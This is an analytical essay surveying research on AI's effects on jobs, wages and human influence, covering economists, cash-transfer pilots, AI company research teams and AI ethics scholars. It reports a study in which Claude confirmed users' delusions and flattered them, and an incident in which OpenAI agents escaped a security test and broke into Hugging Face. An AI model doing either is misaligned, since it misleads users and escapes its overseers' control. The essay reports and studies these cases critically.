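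Anton Korinek is among the leading economists who take permanent marginalisation seriously. At the University of Virginia he set up the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which studies AI powerful enough to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He and Donghyun Suh published *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* in 2024. Their model breaks all work into tasks and ranks them by complexity. Machines take over the simpler tasks first, and workers move to those that remain. In its simplest form, as long as people do only the remaining tasks, the wage is

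w = [(1 − Φ) × Y / L]^(1/σ).

Φ is the share of tasks that machines do, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. The exponent depends on σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh set σ below 1 because a hospital, for example, can't make up for missing nurses by filing its records faster.

Suppose output per worker is 100 units and people still do half the tasks, so the term in square brackets is 50. If machines advance until people do only a tenth of the tasks, output per worker has to reach 500 to keep that term at 50. If it reaches only 300, the term falls to 30, and the wage drops by more than 40 percent even though the economy has tripled.

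Wages depend on how quickly automation shrinks the share of work left to people and how quickly investment raises output. If people can always do some more complex task and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a ceiling, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse to roughly the cost of using a machine for the same work. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

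The collapse depends on such a ceiling existing and machines reaching it, which nobody can yet test. Some customers may also keep paying for a human nurse or pianist even when a machine is as good, which would support some wages. The model doesn't cover Drago and Laine's next claim, that people with low pay will lose their political influence. That claim relies mostly on the history of oil states.

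The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Erik Brynjolfsson directs, works more with data on current jobs. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers, to compare jobs that are highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the others. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs had held steady or grown. In their August 2026 update the gap for young workers was 19 percent, but the title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

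The 13 percent figure in the earlier finding compares employment in exposed junior jobs with employment in less exposed ones. Moneywise shortens it to a 13 percent drop in employment, which makes it sound as if 13 in every 100 jobs had disappeared. If, for example, less exposed junior jobs grew from 100 to 110 while exposed ones fell from 100 to 96, the gap would be about 13 percent, although only four exposed jobs were lost.

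The Stanford comparison accounts for problems at particular firms, such as a fall in sales, by comparing workers within the same firm. Attributing the gap to AI still requires assuming that nothing else hit young people in jobs exposed to AI especially hard. That is plausible but not certain, because technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut back on beginners even without AI.

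Brynjolfsson at Stanford and Korinek at Virginia published a joint research agenda with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto in 2025. Its subjects include who will hold decision-making power and who will earn what. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on choosing which technology to build. AI companies now employ economists too.

Some research groups study only the near term, partly funded by philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Till von Wachter and Benjamin Hyman lead California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* project, which studies whether unemployment benefits support workers affected by AI well enough while they look for new jobs, and whether they also need training. The project will compare people's employment and earnings before and after training. This can make training look more effective than it is, because people often join just after losing a job,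 when their earnings are unusually low and likely to recover anyway. Comparing them with similar people who didn't train would help correct this.

### One gap, several conclusions

People who expect mass joblessness and people who expect a hard transition can both cite the Stanford figures. Anyone who accepts pyramid replacement will read them as the bottom layer starting to disappear, while a labour economist may see a bad start to some careers, which training and unemployment insurance could ease. Moneywise cites the earlier figure to introduce a programme that gives cash to workers.

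The gap doesn't show which side is right, because both expect beginners to suffer first. It would be more informative to know whether the gap is spreading to people in their thirties and forties, as the pyramid account predicts, and whether young people who can't get exposed jobs find others that pay as well. If they do find such jobs, the near-term view would look much stronger, even if the gap kept growing.

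*Resilient by Design*, a paper by the economist Ioana Marinescu, proposes two safety nets that would let governments prepare without knowing whether job losses will be temporary or permanent. AI Adjustment Insurance would extend unemployment benefits and add retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. This suits a world where people lose jobs and then find others. A Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small sum from a tax on the digital sector, and governments could raise the payment if jobs became permanently scarce.

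This seems the most sensible response to the uncertainty, since it doesn't require anyone to forecast the labour market correctly. Its weakness is political, because governments would need to raise the dividend most when workers had the least power to demand it. Starting the payments early would help, because voters could then defend them while their votes and work still gave them influence.

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, likewise says that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace does not justify delay.

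### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute. The original idea was a global fund that would share the gains from AI, starting with the poorest people, until everyone had a minimum income. The institute admitted that nobody had attempted anything on this scale. Even a dollar a day for every person on Earth would cost about $3 trillion a year, several times the annual revenue of the world's largest company.

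In 2020, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. Companies might sign because the promise costs nothing today, but they might try to escape it once it became expensive.

In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was turning the Windfall Trust into a separate nonprofit. Its chief executive, Adrian Brown, previously spent ten years running the Centre for Public Impact, which works with governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls him the founder and describes the Trust as a "policy accelerator". Bloomberg CityLab's *Adrian Brown* says he emphasises "practical preparedness rather than speculative prediction", a different focus from setting up a worldwide fund.

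The Windfall Trust's main practical product is a policy guide, which it presents in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. The Trust says that few policymakers are developing specific responses and that governments have no clear plan for a large economic shock. It intends the Atlas as a starting point for such a plan, and it plans more tools to help governments assess risks and compare scenarios. It doesn't report that any government has adopted a policy because of the Atlas.

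The Trust still pursues the larger ambition in its research. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system in case AI breaks the link between work and income. She is one of the Trust's founding researchers and also worked on the project at the Future of Life Institute. Her case for a global system is strong, because national programmes would leave out countries that use AI but own little of it. It is harder to explain why the countries that own the AI would pay.

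Deric Cheng writes the Trust's newsletter, which has more than 1,000 subscribers. He also reviewed parts of *The Intelligence Curse*, as did David Duvenaud, Liam Patell and Stephen Clare, so people who disagree about how AI might harm society read each other's drafts.

### The AI Dividend

The AI Dividend is a small test of giving cash to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The AI Commons Project, a subsidiary of the nonprofit Fund for Guaranteed Income, and What We Will, an advocacy group for workers affected by AI, started payments in late March 2026. They announced that 25 to 50 workers would receive $1,000 a month for a year, to spend however they like.

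The organisers of a basic income program for workers displaced by AI had $300,000, enough to pay 25 people $1,000 a month for a year with nothing left for staff. Paying 50 people would cost $600,000. Thubron reports in *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* that the organisers' goal of distributing $3 million in 2026 depends on persuading AI companies to contribute. That sum would support 250 people for a year.

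By May the programme had nearly 50 participants. In Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026), the Fund's executive director, Nicholas Salazar, said payments would last six to twelve months. The stipend was now "up to" $1,000, and participants also got training and mentoring. The $300,000 budget covers exactly six months of full payments of $1,000 a month for 50 people. The organisers were also working with about 270 people whom the software company Oracle had laid off, far more than they could pay.

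Calling this a basic income is misleading. BIEN (2026), an international network that promotes basic income, notes that the programme doesn't meet its definition. Salazar agrees that basic income is universal, unconditional and permanent, whereas his programme is temporary and for workers displaced by AI. In Marinescu's scheme, the programme is closer to adjustment insurance than to the Digital Dividend.

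The only results so far are participants' own accounts. Dean Grey, a former trucker who couldn't find an entry-level technology job after hundreds of applications, told Business Insider that the money was "such a boon". He especially valued the structure and company. He is building a chatbot that helps newly unemployed people with questions about benefits and healthcare. With about 50 participants, the organisers could learn a lot about what helps individuals but would struggle to show that the payments got people back to work faster.

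Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund a much larger earlier study, which gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Thubron reports that the $1,000 group spent more on food and housing and worked slightly fewer hours, but their physical health and long-term finances didn't improve significantly. Other pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026).

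Trials like these can show whether cash helps someone through a bad year, but not how people would live after losing work for good, because recipients know the payments will stop and they will need a job again. The trials also don't resolve the problem, raised by Kulveit's group, that citizens would depend on money a government could withhold.

Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubts that any government could afford monthly payments to much of its population. He told Business Insider that he would rather expand unemployment insurance and help those in most need, and that he finds it hard to imagine an economy that doesn't need most people's labour. His budget objection is strong for today's economy but weaker for the one that Korinek and Suh model, where output can grow quickly while wages collapse. A government able to tax that output could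 afford much larger payments.

| Group | Main concern | People | Money | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Labs | Keeping people economically useful | Drago | — | Preparing to launch in its founder's 2025 interview |
| Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, University of Virginia | Wages if AI can do most work | Korinek | — | Wage model with Suh |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | AI's measurable effects on jobs | Brynjolfsson, Chandar, Chen | — | 19 percent employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs |
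| California Policy Lab | Benefits and training for affected workers | von Wachter, Hyman | — | Study under way |
| Windfall Trust | Sharing AI's gains and preparing governments | Brown, Yelizarova, Cheng | — | Windfall Policy Atlas |
| AI Dividend | Cash and training for displaced workers | Cort, Salazar | $300,000 in hand; $3 million sought | Nearly 50 participants; only personal accounts |

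## Teams inside AI companies that study effects on society

In early 2026 Anton Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to join Anthropic, where he leads a project on how very powerful AI could change the economy. The companies that run chatbots keep a record of what people ask AI to do, which neither his wage model nor payroll data can show.

### The case for doing the research inside a company

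Anthropic argues that the builders of the most advanced AI have information that nobody else has, and should tell the public what they learn from it. For example, if junior accountants stopped asking a chatbot to fix a formula and started handing it the whole month-end reconciliation, the chatbot's developer could see the change in its usage records within weeks. Payroll data would show it only after firms had begun hiring fewer juniors. Usage records might also reveal people relying on AI for personal decisions they used to make themselves. Outside researchers can study public collections of chats, but Anthropic (2026) points out that these lean towards casual use.

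The argument is stronger for reliance than for job loss. The log looks the same whether an accountant stopped using Claude because she was laid off or because she switched to ChatGPT. To measure job loss, researchers have to match what people do with AI to what happens to their jobs.

People outside the companies could also do this research. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, recommended that companies let users donate their chats to researchers, publish reports on how people use their products, and try sharing data with researchers directly. Donated chats would come only from people willing to share them, so direct access would give a better sample.

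### Anthropic

Anthropic has the most visible operation of this kind, the Anthropic Institute, which it set up in early 2026 under its co-founder Jack Clark, who became Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder reported that the institute had around 30 people at launch, from three existing teams. One, the Frontier Red Team, tests what Claude could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, so most of that team's work is outside structural risk.

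Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, led by Deep Ganguli, studies how people use Claude and how it affects their thinking, work and relationships. The team had nine members when The Verge profiled it in December 2025, in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Its page, *Societal Impacts*, lists a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. Another study measured how much independence people give to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

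The Economic Research team publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which regularly measures what people use Claude for at work. Besides Korinek, its new staff include Zoë Hitzig, who studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI and now connects the economists' work to model training. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, leads the institute's work on AI and the rule of law.

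In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda that includes many of the questions outside researchers care about. One is how anyone will become a senior lawyer if AI takes over the work of paralegals, which is close to Drago and Laine's worry about pyramid replacement. Others are what happens to a population's beliefs when most people consult the same few models, whether workers can keep any power over changes in their jobs, and whether AI makes surveillance cheaper. The agenda also covers whether AI companies and governments could slow the spread of AI in particular industries, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation.

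None of the published questions addresses what would happen if the leaders of an AI company used its models to take power, which is a central fear of Davidson and his co-authors. Botvinick's project might cover it. But a company would find it awkward to study itself as the possible culprit, so it is safer to leave this subject to outside researchers.

Anthropic expects the institute's findings to reach its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term good. Perhaps 15 to 20 people at the institute study effects on society, a guess that assumes the economics team is about as large as Societal Impacts. Most of their work, including Korinek's project, is related to structural AI risk but not dedicated to it.

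### OpenAI

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which did much of the company's policy research. Fortune (2024) reported that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other groups. The team's economists went to work for Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist.

Chatterji's group wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) with the Harvard economist David Deming. The paper's other authors included Tom Cunningham and Hitzig, who have both since left OpenAI. The researchers had a model sort a large sample of messages by subject, and found that use outside work had grown faster than use at work, reaching more than 70 percent of the total by mid-2025.

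OpenAI also worked with the MIT Media Lab on *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The team analysed millions of conversations for emotional content, then ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to text or voice versions of the chatbot. An experiment like this can separate the chatbot's effect from differences between the people who choose to use it. Anthropic's studies mostly rely on usage records, which can't do this alone.

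According to The Verge's profile, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic's other large competitors had a direct equivalent of Ganguli's Societal Impacts team. Companies run safety teams for obvious harms such as scams, but the Societal Impacts team has a wider purpose.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's researchers in this area include Allan Dafoe and the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Dafoe co-wrote the company's main safety paper, but it leaves out structural risks. Gabriel led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a very long report that considers, among many other topics, what could happen when millions of people's AI assistants interact.

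Gabriel also co-wrote *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper closer to structural risk, with Nenad Tomašev and others at the company. They expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. A crash among the agents could then spread to the ordinary economy, and people with better agents could keep getting better deals. They recommend designing these markets deliberately rather than letting them develop by accident. The paper counts as dedicated work because the danger it describes could arise without a faulty agent or a malicious owner.

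Microsoft has concentrated more on jobs. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft Research classified 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, recording what the user wanted separately from what the AI did. If someone asks why a printer is jammed, for example, the user is operating office equipment while the AI is doing something closer to teaching. An AI that explains how to fix printers therefore threatens help desk jobs more than the job of the person using the printer. Newspapers turned the results into lists of jobs that AI would eliminate, and Microsoft replied that the study measured where chatbots are useful, not which jobs would disappear. Separately, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates how AI use spreads between countries.

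| Company | Team or main people | Size | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Societal Impacts (Ganguli) | 9 (December 2025) | Studies of how people use Claude |
| Anthropic | Economic Research (Korinek and Hitzig among its staff) | — | Anthropic Economic Index |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute (Clark), which includes both teams above | About 30 at launch | Research agenda (May 2026) |
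| OpenAI | Economic research (Chatterji) | — | *How People Use ChatGPT* |
| Google DeepMind | Gabriel, Dafoe, Tomašev | — | *Virtual Agent Economies* |
| Microsoft | Tomlinson and colleagues; AI Economy Institute | — | *Working with AI* |

### How a usage index works

Anthropic's studies depend on a tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio*. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. Researchers see the descriptions and counts but not the conversations, and the tool discards any group so small that it could identify someone.

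Anthropic's Economic Index studies how people use Claude for work. Ganguli told Axios that his team took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept those about work (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). The team then matched each conversation to the closest task in a US Department of Labor list of tasks by occupation. A request to find the bug in a payment program, for example, counts towards a software task. The team also recorded whether the user handed the task over to Claude, which Anthropic calls automation, or worked through it with Claude. In the first report, about 43 percent of the matched use was automation, and in the other 57 percent users worked through the task with Claude.

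The index therefore measures how Claude's work conversations divide between tasks, not how much of each job AI does. In the first report, about 37 percent of the conversations concerned computing, though only around 3 percent of American workers have computing jobs. Programmers use Claude far more than, for example, plumbers do. The figures also move when the product changes. After Anthropic released a model that was especially good at coding, coding's share of use rose in the next report (Anthropic, 2025). That might be because programmers' work changed, or because programmers moved to Claude from a competitor.

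Later editions of the index added more places and firms. In a September 2025 report on uneven adoption, Anthropic (2025) cited a survey in which 40 percent of American employees said they use AI at work, double the share two years earlier. A company has to survey people if it wants to know about those who don't use its product, and Anthropic now plans to run its own monthly survey alongside the index.

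The best evidence that the Anthropic Economic Index is useful is a 2025 payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists outside the company. They used the index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which people mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. The finding required both the payroll data and the index, and because Anthropic publishes the index's data, the economists didn't need anyone inside the company to do the analysis.

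### The study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the most direct attempt so far to detect a loss of human influence in real data. Mrinank Sharma, who then led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, designed and ran the experiments with technical help from his colleague Miles McCain. Two outside co-authors supervised the work. Raymond Douglas was at ACS Research and the University of Toronto, and David Duvenaud, a former Anthropic employee, was also at Toronto. Both had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* a year earlier, so they had some reason to expect evidence of such a loss, while Anthropic had reason to hope for none.

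Sharma and his co-authors call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, against her own values. Or she might submit a public comment that the AI wrote for her and that she doesn't quite believe.

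Losing a skill doesn't meet the definition on its own. People who rely on GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but they still go where they want. The skill loss Margaret Mitchell described to CBS News is therefore mostly outside the definition, unless a person needs the skill to judge things well.

Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated three kinds, one for each part of the definition, from none to severe. The potential was severe for beliefs if the AI confirmed a delusion, such as a belief in a government plot against the user, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

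The study covered 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding help, and those where the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. It also checked for four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, growing attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state.

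The researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95 percent were within one level of each other. This is a loose test, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would pass for every conversation except the severe ones. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe, which probably lowered the published rates a little.

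| Kind | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column counts moderate as well as severe cases, which is why signs of distorted action are slightly more common than severe potential for it. These signs included a user reporting regret or acting on a false belief. The figures are minimums, because someone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not be counted. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

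A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs, if its users and behaviour resembled Claude's. The risk also varied by topic, with around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle having moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. In another, it agreed with increasingly elaborate stories of persecution. The paper attributes phrases to users, such as "it wasn't me" from people who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. A model wrote these phrases as illustrations to protect privacy, so they may not be anyone's exact words.

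To find out whether users minded, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or judgement. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

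Companies use people's preferences to train their models, so the researchers tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people will prefer. They used 360 prompts written to get Claude to take over a decision, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. This selection didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. Anthropic's training signal therefore didn't strongly encourage such answers, at least on these artificial prompts, but it didn't discourage them either.

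Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't claim that the models caused it. Different kinds of people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems.

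ICML accepted *Who's in Charge?* for its 2026 conference, but the study covers only one week of conversations with one company's customers, and it examines each conversation separately. Software came up in about 40 percent of the conversations, whereas most use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with work. ChatGPT could therefore have a higher overall rate, or a lower one if its models disagree with users more. With no comparison group, the study can't show whether the people who followed Claude's advice would have done better alone.

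The study's bigger limit is that it measures something different from gradual disempowerment. A paralegal might have accurate beliefs, know what she values and act on it, and still lose her job and her influence over the government. Sharma and his co-authors accept that Kulveit's scenario could occur with or without the harm they measured. They suggest the two could be connected because teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' output doesn't reflect what their human members value, more and more of the economy and culture won't either. The study didn't test this. The low rate of severe cases is therefore little reassurance about gradual disempowerment, and a high rate wouldn't have proved that it was a danger.

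In its summary for general readers, Anthropic stresses that users sought these answers and gave up their judgement voluntarily, while Claude obliged. The transcripts support this, but Anthropic decides how readily Claude obliges, so it doesn't shift much responsibility to the users. Anthropic does accept in the summary that Claude should flatter people less, and that safeguards that check one exchange at a time will miss a pattern that builds up over weeks.

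### When the findings are unwelcome

In December 2025, Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous sources who thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. The sources connected this with the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Cunningham, who had left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in his farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

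OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Management had been franker in an internal memo, quoted in Briefly's summary of the same article. The gist was that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but it is also the leading company putting AI into the world, and people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

That is a reasonable position for a company, but it partly supports Cunningham's complaint, because a research team that has to present a solution with every problem will tend to report fewer problems. The evidence for actual suppression is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources and outsiders can't read unpublished papers.

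Two more researchers resigned in February 2026. Sharma, the departing head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, had published the disempowerment study only weeks before and warned that "the world is in peril" (CNN, 2026). Hitzig, who left OpenAI, feared that AI could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent (CNN, 2026). Neither remark shows that a company blocked a finding. Hitzig then joined the Anthropic Institute, so she evidently still thought that someone could do useful research inside an AI company.

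Ganguli told The Verge that his job is to find "inconvenient truths" that companies have incentives not to publicise. That promise alone is weak evidence. The disempowerment study is stronger evidence, because Anthropic published the finding that its users like conversations that may harm them, along with a rising trend that coincided with its own product releases. A harder test would come if the economists found that Anthropic's largest business customers were using Claude to cut staff. That result would embarrass the people who pay the company, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if Anthropic withheld it.

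Anthropic's structure doesn't remove the conflict. Clark runs the institute and co-founded the company it studies, and Anthropic announced the institute in the same post as an expansion of its public policy team. The outside economists Anthropic funds have some distance from the company but still depend on it for research grants, which SiliconANGLE (2025) put at $10,000 to $50,000.

### What outsiders can check

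Anthropic has partly followed CDT's recommendation of direct sharing. In 2026 it let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes it is the first AI company to allow independent public studies of its usage data. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

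The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information and accuracy, and gave it no other say in the findings. The details are in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Anthropic withheld or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading results.

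The Stanford group's findings are worth comparing with those of the disempowerment study. In more than half the conversations, people gave Claude work with real consequences, often legal or financial questions. But in nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it wrote. This suggests that people often stay in charge when they delegate something important, at least when they are working alone. METR's early results on coding suggest that newer models save people more time than older ones did.

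The pilot also showed that a model can easily mislead researchers who rely on it to read conversations. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. Its descriptions also tend to assume the worst, partly because the instructions favour stating harms clearly. The disempowerment study avoided forcing Claude to find problems by allowing a rating of "none". Its written descriptions could still have assumed the worst, and Sharma and his co-authors noticed that some didn't accurately reflect the conversations.

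Outside groups first tried their questions on a public collection, but some questions that worked there gave misleading answers on conversations with Claude. The groups couldn't catch these errors by reading the conversations, because privacy rules kept them on Anthropic's servers. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, which is a good reason to think the company could safely share more of this kind of data.

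Outsiders can now download the results that the three groups received. Sharma's team also published its rating instructions, so OpenAI or Google could apply them to their own users' conversations, and academics could try them on public chats. Outsiders still can't see the raw conversations or any studies that a company decides not to publish.

Business use is the most important gap. The pilot left out Anthropic's corporate customers, and the disempowerment study covered only its consumer service. Kulveit and his co-authors worry most about handovers by firms and governments, which would mostly show up in the accounts that outside researchers have not yet seen.

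## Scholars of AI ethics and political economy

Outside researchers can't see firms' business accounts, but some scholars study what firms and governments hand over to AI by asking the people affected, such as delivery drivers, nurses and public employees. Most of these scholars come from AI ethics, labour studies or political economy, the study of how power and economic life affect each other. They argue that ordinary people are now losing influence to particular companies and officials.

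### A loss with authors

These scholars start by asking who chooses to use an AI system. Warehouse workers don't choose the software that sets their quotas, and people applying for benefits don't choose the software that checks their claims. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) conclude from more than a decade of examples that such systems strengthen the organisations that deploy them and leave other people less able to contest a decision. They write for the AI Now Institute, a research group that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in New York in 2017. Their argument applies even to AI that isn't very capable. A benefits system full of errors can cut people off as easily as an accurate one, and those people will find it harder to learn why.

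Data & Society, another New York research institute, makes a similar case about work. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, report that Amazon builds simulations of its warehouses from artificially generated data and uses them to design jobs and set performance targets. A worker who thinks a target is impossible has to dispute figures based partly on simulated people. Amazon has also automated much of its personnel work. Mateescu and colleagues say this made it harder for staff to raise grievances, and that the company used it against the union during the first election at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama.

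Their best example from government is Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A recent federal law makes recipients prove periodically that they work, so state agencies have to process millions of checks, and some are trying to use AI for this. Legislators created the paperwork that the software is supposed to handle. If someone loses insurance because the software misreads a payslip, it would be odd to say that AI had gradually eroded their influence.

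AI's role in layoffs is less clear. According to Mateescu and colleagues, Salesforce, Amazon and Walmart used AI as an excuse to dismiss tens of thousands of people. If AI was only an excuse, the companies might have cut the jobs anyway. The workers are no better off either way, but the cause matters to anyone deciding whether to regulate the software or the dismissals.

Mateescu's team held 15 interviews with 21 experts in mid-2025 and combined them with published research and press reports. The experts covered fields from call centres to film and included labour leaders, policy specialists and researchers with ties to workers. They can explain how employers use AI, but they can't say how many use it badly. Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype* announces a further study across industries for 2026, which might help answer that question.

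The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, asks workers to do some of the research themselves. In the *Data Workers' Inquiry*, a project of DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute, people who prepare data for AI systems investigate their own workplaces and publish the results as reports, films and zines. They have described sexual and psychological abuse as well as attempts to form unions. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues defend the method in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, arguing that studies of these workers have largely left out their voices.

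DAIR has also published *Driven Down*, a report on how workplace technology helps Amazon underpay drivers and avoid responsibility for their conditions. It draws on many in-depth interviews. Adrienne Williams, who worked on the report, is a former Amazon driver and organiser, so she probably knew better than most academics what to ask. But people who volunteer for such projects may have had worse experiences than their colleagues, so the findings are better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are.

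All three institutes expect employers, AI companies and officials to gain influence at the expense of workers and the public. Foundations, including the Humanity AI coalition, help fund this work. The institutes' remedies mostly aim to shift power back. Brennan and colleagues consider worker organising the clearest path to this. They also want firm legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI and an end to companies assessing their own products. Mateescu and colleagues cite an arbitrator's ruling that managers at the news site Politico broke the AI terms of a union contract because their editing tools fell short of journalistic standards.

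The Politico ruling shows that such terms can bind an employer. But Mateescu and colleagues, citing a Brookings Institution report, note that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to have the least access to unions.

Breaking up large companies has also been difficult. Brennan and colleagues were encouraged when the US Justice Department proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search and then asked the court to make it sell its Chrome browser. The judge declined in September 2025. Their claim that AI had no profitable uses even on the horizon has also held up poorly, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because if the AI industry is making more money than they expected, it has more power to misuse.

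### Why the wording matters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later DAIR (2023) published a reply. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* names the reply's writers as Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", which in their view credits software with agency that belongs to its builders, and to its suggestion that society would have to adapt. They wrote that the race to build larger models was a set of decisions driven by profit.

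Anuli Akanegbu studied how Black workers in Atlanta learn AI skills. In Data & Society's *(404) Job Not Found*, she says that the emphasis on AI training makes workers responsible for adapting when government and industry should answer for their own decisions.

The dispute over wording returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Many headlines said the AI had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, called the incident a failure of basic engineering and accountability that OpenAI could have prevented. She thinks talk of autonomous machines benefits OpenAI because it shifts blame away from the company and makes its product sound powerful. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that this kind of hype leads regulators to the wrong remedies. The neuroscientist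 Anil Seth told Fortune (2026) that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI harder to control.

Khlaaf is right to hold OpenAI responsible, but OpenAI's responsibility doesn't depend on her further claim that the agents had no autonomy or intent. If a dog bites someone, its owner may have to pay even though nobody told the dog to bite. Similarly, OpenAI can be fully liable even if the agents did things no engineer asked for. Engineers also need words for what the agents did so they can prevent it from happening again.

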